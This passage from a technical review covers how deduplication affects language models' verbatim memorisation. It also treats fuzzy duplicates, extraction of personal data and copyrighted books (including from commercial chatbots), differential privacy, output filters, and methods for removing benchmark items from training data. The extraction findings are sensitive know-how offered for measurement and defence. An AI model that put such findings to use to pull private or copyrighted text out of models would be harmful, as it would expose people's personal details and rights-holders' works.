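Biderman and colleagues suggest that the extra half-epoch of training for the deduplicated Pythia models may have offset the benefit of deduplication. At the rate that Kandpal and colleagues measured, going from 0.9 to 1.45 epochs would roughly double copying. That would shrink a tenfold reduction to a fivefold one, which would still be easy to see.

On C4, the model trained without near-duplicate documents still copied 7 times less after two epochs than the model trained on the original data did after one. The model trained without repeated passages, also after two epochs, copied 11 times less. Unequal amounts of training can therefore explain only part of the gap.

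The extra half-epoch may also have less effect than an exact repeat would. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that the Pythia training program joined documents and cut them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. The second pass used the same documents, but not necessarily the same sequences.

#### What the researchers counted

A few frequently copied passages can greatly change the share of a model's output that is copied while barely changing the number of distinct passages it copies. Suppose 1.5% of a model's output is copies of one licence, and another 0.1% consists of 10,000 other copied passages. If deduplication stopped the model from producing the licence, the copied share would fall 16-fold, from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the number of distinct copied passages would fall only from 10,001 to 10,000.

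Differences in what the studies counted do not explain the gap, because large reductions appear in more than one kind of count. Kandpal and colleagues counted distinct passages on C4 and found a 21-fold reduction, while Nasr and colleagues found a slight increase in the share of copied output on The Pile.

Different rules about which matches count may have contributed. Nasr and colleagues discarded repetitive strings such as blank space and lists of numbers. They found that 0.16% of the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model was copied, while Lee and colleagues had found more than 5%. The two teams also generated their text differently, so the filter may explain only some of this thirtyfold difference. If the original C4 model often copied repetitive strings, a filter like this would have made the effect of deduplication look smaller.

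#### Free generation or the true opening

The model trained without repeated passages copied 9 to 21 times less than the original in free generation, but only 3 times less when Carlini and colleagues prompted both models with the openings of passages. Both results come from the same two models, so differences in corpus, model size or training cannot explain why the reductions differ.

To produce a passage freely, a model has to generate the opening and then continue it correctly:

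P(passage) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

Deduplication can make a model less likely to generate the opening of a passage and less likely to continue from the opening to the rest. When a prompt supplies the opening, only the second effect matters. For example, if deduplication made the opening seven times less likely and the rest three times less likely, the model would produce the passage 21 times less often in free generation but only three times less often when prompted with the opening. The true split between the two effects is unknown.

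The two kinds of test also find partly different passages. Nasr and colleagues compared them on a set of Pile sequences, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. Prompting with the true opening recovered 30.1% of the sequences, while freely generating several hundred billion tokens recovered 14.5%. Only about a third of the sequences that the model completed when prompted also appeared in its free output.

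Biderman and colleagues prompted the Pythia models with true openings, so their result should be compared with the threefold reduction on C4. If the extra half-epoch also doubled copying, the reduction would be only about 1.5-fold. This figure is rough because the estimate for epochs comes from free generation, but it shows how a real benefit could look slight. This does not explain the results of Nasr and colleagues, who did not use true openings and found almost no reduction. Those results are most likely due to licences and other repeated passages left inside documents.

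### Experiments since 2023

No one seems to have published a newer large-scale comparison of copying in models trained with and without deduplication. The survey by Xiong and colleagues bases its account of deduplication on the work of Lee and Kandpal. The 2026 study of fill-in-the-middle training by von Arx and Dieudonné does too, but it adds its own evidence that repeated text is easier to extract.

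Recent comparisons of deduplication methods do not measure extraction. Wang and colleagues judged their passage-level method by benchmark scores and cited Lee and colleagues for the effect of deduplication on copying. Chudnovsky and colleagues described the harm of repetition as wasted computation.

Newer work on verbatim copying mostly varies repetition within a single corpus. The strongest evidence of this kind that repeating a passage more often makes a model copy it more comes from the Hubble models, which were trained on data with randomly inserted passages. But these experiments use known passages with known copy counts. A real deduplication pipeline has to find the repeats first, so a comparison of models trained with and without deduplication also includes the effects of the pipeline's errors.

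*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a narrower deletion experiment, which removes every exact copy of a few chosen passages, whereas deduplication normally leaves one copy of everything. It starts from a partly trained model with a billion parameters and selects 1,000 training sequences that the model can complete from their first 25 tokens. It then replaces every training sequence that contains any of these word for word, to test whether a model can complete text that it never trained on in exactly that form.

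*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* used counts of exact and near-duplicates, among other features, to predict which sequences three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters would memorise during fine-tuning. In highly repetitive datasets, the duplicate counts alone predicted memorisation well. For chat logs and the Enron emails, combining the counts with features of the text worked better than using the model's loss and gradients in two of the three models. This suggests that removing repeats would prevent much of the copying from such datasets, but duplicates could predict memorisation without causing it.

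Copying depends on training settings as well as repetition, so comparing one developer's deduplicated model with another's original is risky. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that billion-parameter models recalled less text word for word when they trained in smaller batches on the same total number of tokens. Lee and colleagues' models and the Pythia models both trained in batches of roughly two million tokens, so batch size is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

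The largest models in these comparisons of training with and without deduplication have 12 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The main K2-Horizon models trained on more than 70 times as much text. Larger models copy more, but in a larger corpus each passage is a smaller share of the training data, so the reduction measured on C4 or The Pile may not be the same for the K2-Horizon models.

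## What can still be extracted after deduplication

A deduplication program deletes text only if it finds a match for it. A model can therefore still learn to copy passages that occur once, and passages whose copies differ too much for the program to match them. The main remaining source of copying is fuzzy duplicates, which are lightly altered copies of a passage.

### How much an altered copy counts

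In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (*Nature Communications*, January 2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye of Imperial College London measured the effect of fuzzy duplicates. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted half of them into 100 public-domain books. Each inserted passage went into one book, as an exact copy and nine altered copies. They then trained four existing models of 1 to 3 billion parameters (GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2) on the books for one epoch.

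A membership inference test measured how well each model's token probabilities separated the planted passages from the others. The team repeated the training with 1 to 10 exact copies of each passage and found the number, ν, that made the test equally accurate. The value of one altered copy relative to an exact one is

ρ = (ν − 1) / (10 − 1)

An altered copy with a ρ of 1 counts as much as an exact copy, and one with a ρ of 0 adds nothing. In one run with ten tokens replaced, a set of ten passages had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Every set contains one exact copy, so subtracting it from both numbers gives a ρ of 5.36/9, or 0.60.

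With 10% of the tokens replaced, ρ averaged between 0.60 and 0.65 across the four models. With half of them replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. The table gives results for GPT-Neo, with the third column calculated from ρ.

| Tokens replaced in each of nine altered copies | ρ | Equivalent number of exact copies, including the original | Similarity of the model's continuation to the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
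| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 8.0 | 0.134 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 5.1 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Original only | – | 1 | 0.062 |

The last column comes from an extraction test. The model received the first 50 tokens of a passage, and its continuation was scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short n-grams it shared with the real one. Lightly altered copies made passages easier to extract. Copies with half their tokens replaced made passages easier to detect but no easier to extract, which fits the earlier finding that loss changes before a model starts copying. Extraction was rare throughout. Even with ten exact copies, the model completed only 4 of 100 passages word for word.

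Inserting text lowered ρ less than replacing it. When Shilov and colleagues put one random token between every 20 tokens of the passage, ρ was 0.83, and with ten random tokens in each gap it was 0.70. Scattering the same 20-token pieces separately through the books gave only 0.48, so the models were linking pieces across the inserted tokens. Changing the order of tokens had a larger effect, with ρ falling to about 0.53 when just 10% of token pairs were reversed.

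The absolute amount of memorisation in this experiment is a poor guide to how much a large model would memorise, because the team chose learning rates that made memorisation visible and trained on only 8.8 million tokens. ρ is more likely to be similar in a large model, since it barely changed with the learning rate, the membership test or the model family.

### Shared tokens matter more than shared meaning

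The team also tested whether a model learns a passage from text with the same meaning. Replacing ten tokens with words that fit the context gave a ρ of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random words. Replacing five more tokens with fitting words cancelled that gain.

Paraphrases contributed less. Nine paraphrases by Llama 3 had a ρ of 0.13, and those by GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.34. GPT-4o's paraphrases also kept more of the original wording, averaging 29 of the passage's 4-grams compared with 8 for Llama 3's. Replacing 20 tokens at random, which garbles the meaning, had the same effect as GPT-4o's paraphrases. Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

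These results concern the wording of a passage. A model can still learn the facts from paraphrases, as Wei and colleagues found when their models gave personal details after training on reworded biographies.

### Why a 50-token match misses altered copies

Pipelines that search for repeated passages, usually with suffix arrays, commonly look for identical runs of at least 50 tokens. If two copies of a 100-token passage differ in only one token, the search still finds the match, because at least 50 identical tokens remain on one side of the change. If they differ at the 34th and 67th tokens, the longest shared run is 33 tokens and the search misses the match.

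Deduplication that removes exact repeats of 50 tokens can miss near-copies. In a 100-token passage, changing two tokens at random positions leaves no unchanged run of 50 about 26% of the time. Changing five does so 83% of the time, and changing ten does so 99% of the time. Yet GPT-Neo learned almost four-fifths as much from a copy with five changes as from an exact one.

Comparing whole documents also misses near-copies if the changes are scattered. If a fraction *c* of the tokens in a long document changes at random, about (1 − *c*)^13 of its 13-grams remain. Two equally long documents must share 89% of their 13-grams to have a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, so fewer than one token in 100 can change.

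An edit-distance check would recognise most lightly altered copies, but pipelines such as the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report* apply it only to pairs of documents that MinHash has flagged as possible duplicates. MinHash would rarely flag two long articles that share one altered paragraph, so the check would usually not run on them.

### Fuzzy duplicates in a cleaned corpus

Shilov and colleagues searched for fuzzy duplicates in SlimPajama, a web and book corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which shrank it by almost half. More than 700,000 sequences of 100 tokens still occurred at least 1,000 times each.

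The team sampled 100 sequences that each had about 1,000 exact copies, searched 5% of the corpus for near-copies and scaled up the counts. On average, a sequence had about 3,000 further copies within ten token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some of these came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Others were software licences with different formatting, or nearly identical excerpts from books.

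At ten edits, a fuzzy duplicate is equivalent to between 0.6 and 0.8 of an exact copy (ρ), so 3,000 fuzzy duplicates are equivalent to 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. The 1,000 exact copies bring the total to between 2,800 and 3,400. An auditor who counted only exact copies would report about a third of the effective repetition.

Removing the exact copies and every fuzzy duplicate that shares a run of 50 tokens with the sequence would still leave about 6,000 fuzzy duplicates within 30 edits of it. If each counts for at least 0.3 of an exact copy, the model would still train on the equivalent of more than 1,800 copies, compared with the 1,000 exact copies removed.

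This arithmetic assumes that thousands of altered copies add up in the same way as the nine in the experiment. It also describes heavily repeated text, which the team chose deliberately. They do not expect a random passage to have many fuzzy duplicates. A real pipeline would also delete some of the remaining copies, because fuzzy duplicates can share long runs of tokens with one another. Requiring only 20 matching tokens would catch more of them, but thousands would remain and the search would delete more ordinary text.

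Chat logs may be another source of extractable text. In *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an article for Imperial College, Ntumba (2026) gives the example of colleagues who ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite slides and draft talking points about one confidential project. If the developer trains on those conversations, the requests all pass an exact-match filter even though they share names and phrases. The example is hypothetical, and the experiment did not use chat logs.

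### Text that occurs only once

The Hubble experiments showed that models rarely reproduce passages that occur only once in the training data. When a model completes a 50-token passage after a single exposure, the cause is therefore often something other than memorization of that passage.

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* examines the rarest 6% of the sequences that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters had memorised. Manual inspection found cases that only looked like memorisation from one exposure. In some, the model had memorised part of the sequence and could predict the rest. When the study inserted new sequences into the training data once, using batches of 128 examples, the model memorised at most about 12 tokens of them on average. Larger batches reduced this number, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. Twelve tokens can still be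 enough for a phone number.

Duan and colleagues found some apparent exceptions among sequences that were hard to compress and occurred once in deduplicated training data. Models with 1 and 7 billion parameters memorised only a small share of these sequences, but the memorisation lasted. Some sequences seemed forgotten in one snapshot and reappeared in a later one, although the model had not trained on them again. Small random changes to the parameters also brought hidden sequences back, but sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not.

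Some of these sequences may have had fuzzy duplicates. Duan and colleagues print two of them, an automatic reply from a chat-room bot and a blog's legal disclaimer, and both kinds of text tend to recur with small differences. The team's search for repeats required a shared run of 30 tokens, so it can miss such variants.

The first few copies of a passage may matter most. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) reports that each extra copy made a rare sequence more likely to be memorised, but that copies beyond the fifth hardly mattered. This conflicts with the steady rise that Carlini and colleagues measured up to 900 copies. If the 2024 finding is right, cutting a passage from 100 copies to five does little to reduce memorisation, and most of the benefit comes from cutting it from five to one.

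### Personal details

Deduplication does not remove personal data that occurs once, and it often misses data that occurs many times. A line with someone's name, phone number and email address may have only 30 tokens. If forty different web pages carried that line, a search for repeated 50-token runs would not find it, and a comparison of whole pages would treat them as forty different documents. The model would still train on the details forty times, well above the 16 copies that were enough to expose details in the Hubble biographies.

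Copy count doesn't reliably predict which personal details are most at risk of extraction. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which personal details could be extracted from fine-tuned models. Details in document headers were among the most frequent in one dataset, yet the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Wei and colleagues found that the Hubble models memorised occupations, email addresses and identification codes from the same biography to different degrees. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger and longer-trained models repeat more email addresses and phone numbers.

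A model can reveal some personal information without copying text verbatim. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs with invented usernames and asked an 8-billion-parameter model which of ten usernames matched a described personality. No log stated the description, but the model chose correctly 34% of the time for logs with 64 copies, compared with 10% for guessing. Removing names and numbers doesn't solve this, because contextual clues can sometimes reveal personal attributes without direct identifiers (*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, 2026).

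### Famous books

Well-known books appear in a corpus in several forms. Editions vary in spelling and punctuation, and reviews, study guides and fan pages quote passages. If two complete editions of a novel differ in one token in 50, scattered at random, their Jaccard similarity on 13-grams is only about 0.62, so deduplication with a threshold of 0.8 keeps both. Most quotations appear in otherwise different documents, so whole-document deduplication keeps them too.

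The share of a book that a model memorises varies widely from book to book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that Llama 3.1 70B memorised 95% of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* but 0.4% of the short-story collection *Drown*. Models of similar size also differ. Llama 2 70B memorised 17% of the same Harry Potter book, and Qwen 2.5 72B memorised 7%.

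A predictable style can make a book look memorised, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compares four books in Llama 3.1's training data with recent books by the same authors. For each 50-token passage, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would generate it given the preceding 50 tokens. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the same author's newer book. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter model had memorised almost none of *Killer Instinct*, but 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

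All four books were in the same training collection, so one complete copy was not enough for the model to memorise a book. Extra exposure through quotations and further copies probably explains much of the difference. Quotations also affected the comparison, because the newer book paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already learned. The researchers had to remove those quotations before setting the threshold.

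Memorised text is not always practical to extract. Some passages in *The Da Vinci Code* were so improbable that sampling one would take longer than the age of the universe. Sampling would reproduce 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models in August and September 2025. The figures below are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered in long, nearly identical stretches.

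| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book. The settings differed between models, and they warn against using the figures to rank the models. The results also can't show how well each company deduplicated its data, since a model can memorise a book from legitimate quotations as well as from missed copies.

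Models from different developers tend to recall the same texts. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) ranked famous texts by how accurately each model predicted them. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.88 or higher within each of three groups of models, where 1 means identical rankings. The models showed no such agreement on obscure documents. Famous texts therefore seem to be similarly common in different developers' corpora, whatever cleaning each developer does.

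Complete copies of books in the training data may also matter. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that the longest passages that fine-tuned models copied from books were mostly absent from two large web corpora, which suggests that the models were trained on whole books rather than scattered excerpts. It also reports a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and the share memorised. That correlation is less secure. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that the measure of the memorised share counts matches of only five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper accepts that the longest copied passages are genuine.

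### What other protections add

Differential privacy protects text that occurs only once, which deduplication cannot. It limits how far each training example can move the model's parameters and adds random noise. In its strictest form, it guarantees that including one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε (about 2.7 when ε = 1), so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

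Differentially private training adds noise so that one example can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If a passage occurs in *k* examples, including fuzzy duplicates, the limit for the whole group rises to e^(kε). At ε = 1, ten copies raise it from 2.7 to about 22,000, so repeated text can lose most of the protection. Deduplication makes the guarantee more useful by reducing the number of examples that contain the same information. The noise reduces model quality somewhat. Researchers have adapted the method to fine-tuning, where the dataset is smaller and often more sensitive.

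Developers can also leave some tokens of each passage out of the training loss, so that the model must guess them when reproducing the passage. For repeated text, this works only if the training code omits the same tokens from every copy. Fuzzy duplicates could weaken the protection if a changed word leads the code to omit different tokens, because the model could then learn from one copy the tokens omitted from another.

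Changes to the training method also affect how much a model memorises text that occurs only once. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a method with an adjustable setting for memorisation. Raising the setting from 0 to 0.6 increased memorisation of sequences that occurred once, lowering the loss on their endings from 3.42 to 2.94. The risk of memorisation therefore depends on more than the number of copies.

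Other methods act after the main training. *ParaPO* (2025) proposes a further training step that discourages a model from reproducing its training data. Unlearning methods try to remove chosen text from a finished model, but the three that Wei and colleagues tested also damaged similar text that the model should have kept. Cooper notes that later fine-tuning can restore a model's recall of text from its earlier training.

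An output filter checks the model's text before the user receives it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, describes a filter that stores n-grams from the training data in a Bloom filter. When the model generates a stored n-gram, the program picks different tokens until the match disappears. Such a filter can block single-copy passages and famous books if the developer has indexed them. Like exact deduplication, it can miss text with a few changed words. If a developer releases the model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter.

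Deduplication remains useful alongside these measures because it reduces the copying they have to prevent. It cut the copied share of freely generated text by a factor of 6 to 14 in Lee and colleagues' C4 experiments, and it still helps when someone runs the model without its filters. For a developer with sensitive data, the practical order is to remove personal details and unwanted works first, deduplicate what remains, and then add differential privacy or an output filter where the remaining text warrants them.

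## How to remove test items from the training data

Developers who take a validation set from their own corpus can choose the split so that no copies of the validation text stay in the training data. But the questions in a published benchmark may already be anywhere in the corpus, so developers have to search for them and delete any they find.

### Splitting a corpus

The simplest way to make a validation set is to set aside a random 1% of the documents. But if the corpus holds ten copies of a news story, there is about a 10% chance that at least one lands in the validation set. If one does, other copies almost certainly stay in the training data, so the model is tested on text it was trained on.

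To keep near-duplicates from appearing in both the training and validation sets, the developer first groups them into clusters, for example with MinHash, and then assigns each whole cluster to one set. If the corpus is already split, some clusters may span both sets. In that case, the developer deletes the training copies, as Lee and colleagues did. Deleting the validation copies would also remove the overlap, but it would change the test, so the scores would no longer be comparable with those of earlier models.

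The clusters must consist of the same units as the test. If a test scores single sentences, clustering whole documents can leave the same sentence in both the training and test data.

### A failed split in hieroglyphic translation

Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026), in *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, traced a failure of this kind. The data come from the largest digital collection of Ancient Egyptian texts and include 18,669 usable training pairs, each a hieroglyphic sentence with its German translation. The public test set has only 50 pairs. In 2024 De Cao and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 61.5 for a model trained on this collection, but the released model scored only 37.0 when Toutou and colleagues ran it. BLEU measures shared short n-grams, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

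Of the 50 German test translations, 16 also occur in the training data. Fifteen match character for character, and one differs only in case, punctuation or spacing. A looser check counts a translation as leaked if at least 70% of its eight-character sequences occur somewhere in the training translations. It flags 25 of the 50.

Toutou and colleagues scored the 16 leaked items and the other 34 separately for five models.

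| Model | All 50 items | 16 leaked items | Other 34 items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 37.0 | 60.3 | 30.9 | 29.4 |
| Same model, retrained with the original script | 42.2 | 77.5 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| Same model, newer training recipe | 46.8 | 83.8 | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Same model, newer recipe, lower learning rate | 47.3 | 77.9 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| A different translation model | 41.9 | 72.8 | 33.7 | 39.1 |

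The groups are small, and the leaked translations are shorter on average (4.1 words against 5.8), which may widen the gap. Even so, the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups don't overlap in four of the five models. Toutou and colleagues write that this holds for all five, but their intervals for the released model, 37.9 to 88.0 and 16.2 to 43.6, do overlap. The leak doesn't explain the reported score of 61.5, because in the paper's simulations the score was only 52.0 even when half the test items were leaked. The original test set is not available, so the cause remains unknown.

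Ancient Egyptian texts repeat set phrases, and 13 of the 16 leaked items are short medical instructions such as "Werde fein zermahlen" ("be finely ground"). The dataset's builders had removed duplicates by comparing only the hieroglyphic side, so different inscriptions with the same German translation stayed in. They had also split the data by sentence, and all 33 documents with sentences in the test set also had sentences in the training set, in one case 804 of them.

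Toutou and colleagues deleted every training sentence from those 33 documents, 28.4% of the training data, and trained one of the models further on the rest. Its score on the leaked items fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. They attribute the small drop to the eight leaked translations that also occur in other documents. For example, "Werde gekocht" ("be cooked") occurs 87 times in the training data, across many papyri.

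The drop may also have been small because the model, which had trained on the full dataset before the deletion, remembered some of the deleted translations. Training a new model from scratch on the cleaned data would distinguish between the two explanations.

For future datasets, Toutou and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Split by source document, so that no document supplies both sides.
2. Cap or drop repeated translations.
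3. Keep the mix of genres similar on both sides.
4. Check that no test translation occurs in the training data.

Toutou and colleagues removed the overlap from the test itself by dropping the 16 leaked items and releasing the remaining 34 as a new test set. This is the only option once a model has finished training, but it changes what the test measures, because the 34 items leave out most of the set phrases that a translator will meet again in new papyri. They therefore advise developers to report scores on both the leaked items and the remaining ones.

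### Searching for a published benchmark

For a published benchmark, the developer first lists the test sets to protect. Items from a test set left off the list can remain in the training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small model that labels chatbot prompts as safe or unsafe. Its developers cleaned the training data against four test sets but not against a fifth, a set of Russian prompts that try to override a chatbot's instructions. They had also used the repository behind that fifth set as a training source, and 27.1% of the set overlapped with the training data.

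The K2 Team prepared 208 benchmarks for *K2-Horizon* and scanned every data source against all of them, but deleted matches only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests these models on one of the other 190 can't assume that the training data is free of that benchmark's test items.

Benchmarks usually come with a training split that anyone may use, so the developer has to decide which splits to protect. For GSM8K and the science benchmark ARC, the K2 Team counted only matches with the test split. *Olmo 3* explains that the Olmo developers search for every split because they also evaluate their models on some of the training splits. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open corpus of mostly permissively licensed text, protects the test split but ignores any n-gram that also occurs in the training split. This prevents false matches on wording that all of a benchmark's questions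 share, but it would also miss a test question that also appears in the benchmark's training split.

If a training source contains an entire benchmark, the developer can remove the benchmark before searching the remaining data for test items. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a pipeline for medical language models, removes the 434 rows of one medical question set this way.

The next step is to separate each item into question, answer and passage. Many reading benchmarks print an encyclopedia passage above each question, and that passage was on the web long before the benchmark existed. A match on the passage alone doesn't expose the answer. If the program treats the item as one block of text, a long passage can outweigh the question and cause the program to delete ordinary encyclopedia pages.

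The program then normalises the items and the training text in the same way. The recipe in *MixtureVitae* converts everything to lower case and deletes stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Deleting them helps catch copies that differ only in those words, but it also shortens the text. If half the words in a 24-word question are stop words, 12 remain, and a search for 13-grams can't find the question.

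The program hashes the n-grams in the normalised items and stores them in an index that records which item each came from. The 32 benchmarks that *MultiSynt/MT* lists amount to about 235 MB of text, so the index fits in memory and the program has to read the corpus only once. Deduplication is much harder because it compares the corpus with itself.

During the scan, the program looks up the n-grams of each training document in the index. The tool in *Olmo 3*, called decon, saves time by checking n-grams only at regular intervals. If it checks one n-gram at every s-th position, it finds every copied run of at least n + s − 1 tokens. With 8-grams and an interval of ten, for example, it could miss a copied run of 16 tokens but not one of 17. The K2 Team uses a modified version of decon that extends each match token by token to find how much of the item the document contains.

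Finally, the program scores the overlap and deletes either the whole document or only the matching part. Deleting only the matching part preserves the rest of a long book that quotes a test passage, but on a quiz page it can leave behind the explanation of the answer or questions altered just enough to escape the search. In the *K2-Horizon* corpus, 966 documents matched GSM8K questions 5,218 times, an average of more than five matches each, so a document with one test question often contains others. The K2 Team deletes whole documents and logs every deletion so others can check the decisions.

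### Rules for what counts as a match

The older rule, from OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, looks for runs of 13 words that a training document shares with a test item. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that work in a computer's command line, applies the simplest form of this rule, in which one shared run is enough. Rules developed since GPT-3 mostly try to avoid deleting text that shares only a common phrase with a test item.

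| Where the rule appears | Length of n-gram | When a document counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, and Ivison and colleagues | 13 | It shares any n-gram with a test item |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 13 | It contains at least 30% of an item's distinct n-grams |
| *K2-Horizon* | 8 for questions | Its overlap score is at least 0.85, with rare n-grams counting for more |
| *MultiSynt/MT* | 8 to 13 | It shares an n-gram that occurs fewer than 10 times in the corpus |
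| *MeditronFO* | 8 | It shares any n-gram, and the two texts differ by at most half when aligned |

Thousands of exam pages could contain the 13-word phrase "According to the passage, which of the following statements best describes the author's". Under the GPT-3 rule, all of them match any test question that contains it. The later rules each have some way of keeping those pages.

Beam's rule keeps documents that share only one 13-gram with a test question, because one 13-gram is a small part of a whole question. Reflection measures overlap as a share of the test item's 13-grams, not the training document's. If a 5,000-token web page quotes a 60-token question in full, the question's 48 13-grams make up about 1% of the page's 4,988, so the Jaccard similarity would be very low. But the page contains all of the question's 13-grams, so Beam's rule deletes it. Reflection chose the 30% threshold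 after testing how many real and false matches different settings produced.

K2-Horizon's rule gives common n-grams little weight, so a stock exam phrase adds almost nothing to the score. The K2 Team also raised decon's default length for questions from 5 tokens to 8, so that a match needs a longer overlap. A page that quotes only the question scores lower than one that quotes the whole item, because the score includes the answer and passage, and it may stay in the corpus.

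The pipeline described in *MultiSynt/MT* uses NeMo Curator, a data-cleaning toolkit that ignores any matching n-gram that occurs ten or more times in the corpus. If forty quiz sites quote the same test question, this rule leaves all forty copies in place, although widely copied questions are the ones a model is most likely to memorise. Deduplicating the corpus first helps by lowering the counts of copied questions, but it doesn't remove copies inside otherwise different pages.

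*MeditronFO* removes test items in two stages. It first searches for training texts that share 8-grams with a test question. This flags many unrelated cases, because medical exam questions often open with wording such as "a 45-year-old man presents to the emergency department with". The pipeline then aligns each flagged text with the test question and deletes it only if no more than half of the text differs. This keeps unrelated cases that share an opening line and still removes lightly reworded copies.

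### The rules applied to a 60-token question

The number of 13-grams in a 60-token question is 60 − 13 + 1 = 48. Thirty per cent of 48 is 14.4, so Beam's rule deletes a document only if it contains at least 15 of the 48. Fifteen consecutive 13-grams cover 15 + 12 = 27 tokens, so a document that quotes 27 consecutive tokens of the question is deleted. Under the GPT-3 rule, 13 consecutive tokens are enough.

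Small edits can instead hide a copied question. Replacing one token changes up to 13 of the question's 48 13-grams. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of replacements needed to hide a full copy.

| Rule | N-grams needed | Shortest copied run that matches | Replaced tokens that can hide a full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | 1 of 48 | 13 tokens | 4 |
| At least 30% of the 13-grams | 15 of 48 | 27 tokens | 3 |
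| Any shared 8-gram | 1 of 53 | 8 tokens | 7 |

Replacing three words can destroy 39 of the 13-grams. The remaining nine are too few for Beam's rule but enough for the GPT-3 rule. Random edits rarely fall in the most damaging places, but a website that rewrites questions to avoid copyright claims could easily change one word in every twelve. A developer who wants to catch such copies needs shorter n-grams and a second check, like MeditronFO's, to remove the false matches.

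Short questions need separate treatment. A question with 15 tokens has only three 13-grams, so a single match exceeds Beam's 30% threshold, and Beam's rule becomes the same as the GPT-3 rule. A question with 12 tokens or fewer has no 13-grams, so both rules miss even a perfect copy. Lowering n for short questions would make them searchable but would also produce many accidental matches. To limit these, the K2 Team requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

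### Deleting too much and too little

Oblakov and colleagues first compared runs of four characters, which would have removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training examples. Four characters is shorter than most words, so almost any two texts in the same language share many such runs. They switched to runs of three words.

Even then, a strict rule for near matches deleted too many harmless Russian examples, because the team had deliberately paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology, and the two groups shared a lot of vocabulary. For the stage that supplied most of the data, they settled on deleting only exact copies of whole messages of at least 40 characters and marking near matches for review. When they audited the finished training data, it still overlapped with 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety test and one of the four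 sets they had cleaned against.

Quoted passages cause most of the false matches in web text. *MultiSynt/MT* reports that 34,969 English documents matched benchmark items, and 23,275 of them (about two-thirds) matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) explains why BoolQ matches so often. The study used the GPT-3 rule to scan samples of four corpora for 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. In nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. The exceptions were BoolQ, SciQ's science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 school and professional subjects. These three matched most often in FineWeb-Edu, whose educational pages resemble encyclopedia articles. The overlap was in the passages, and the study found no sign of leaked answers.

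Deleting every training document that matches a BoolQ test item removes thousands of good encyclopedia pages but keeps few test answers out of the training data. Matching only on the question and answer would avoid deleting most of those pages.

### How much text the searches remove

The searches usually delete very little. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) used decon to search about 62 million web documents for nine benchmarks and marked 243 for removal. The table compares this with three other searches.

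| Training data | Benchmarks | Removed or flagged | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web corpus of Gowtham and colleagues | 9 | 243 documents | 0.0004% |
| English source text of *MultiSynt/MT* | 32 | 34,969 documents | 0.02% |
| Pre-training data of *K2-Horizon* | 18 | 88,625 documents | 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets with a match |
| Post-training data of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 30 | 20,671 examples | 0.09% |

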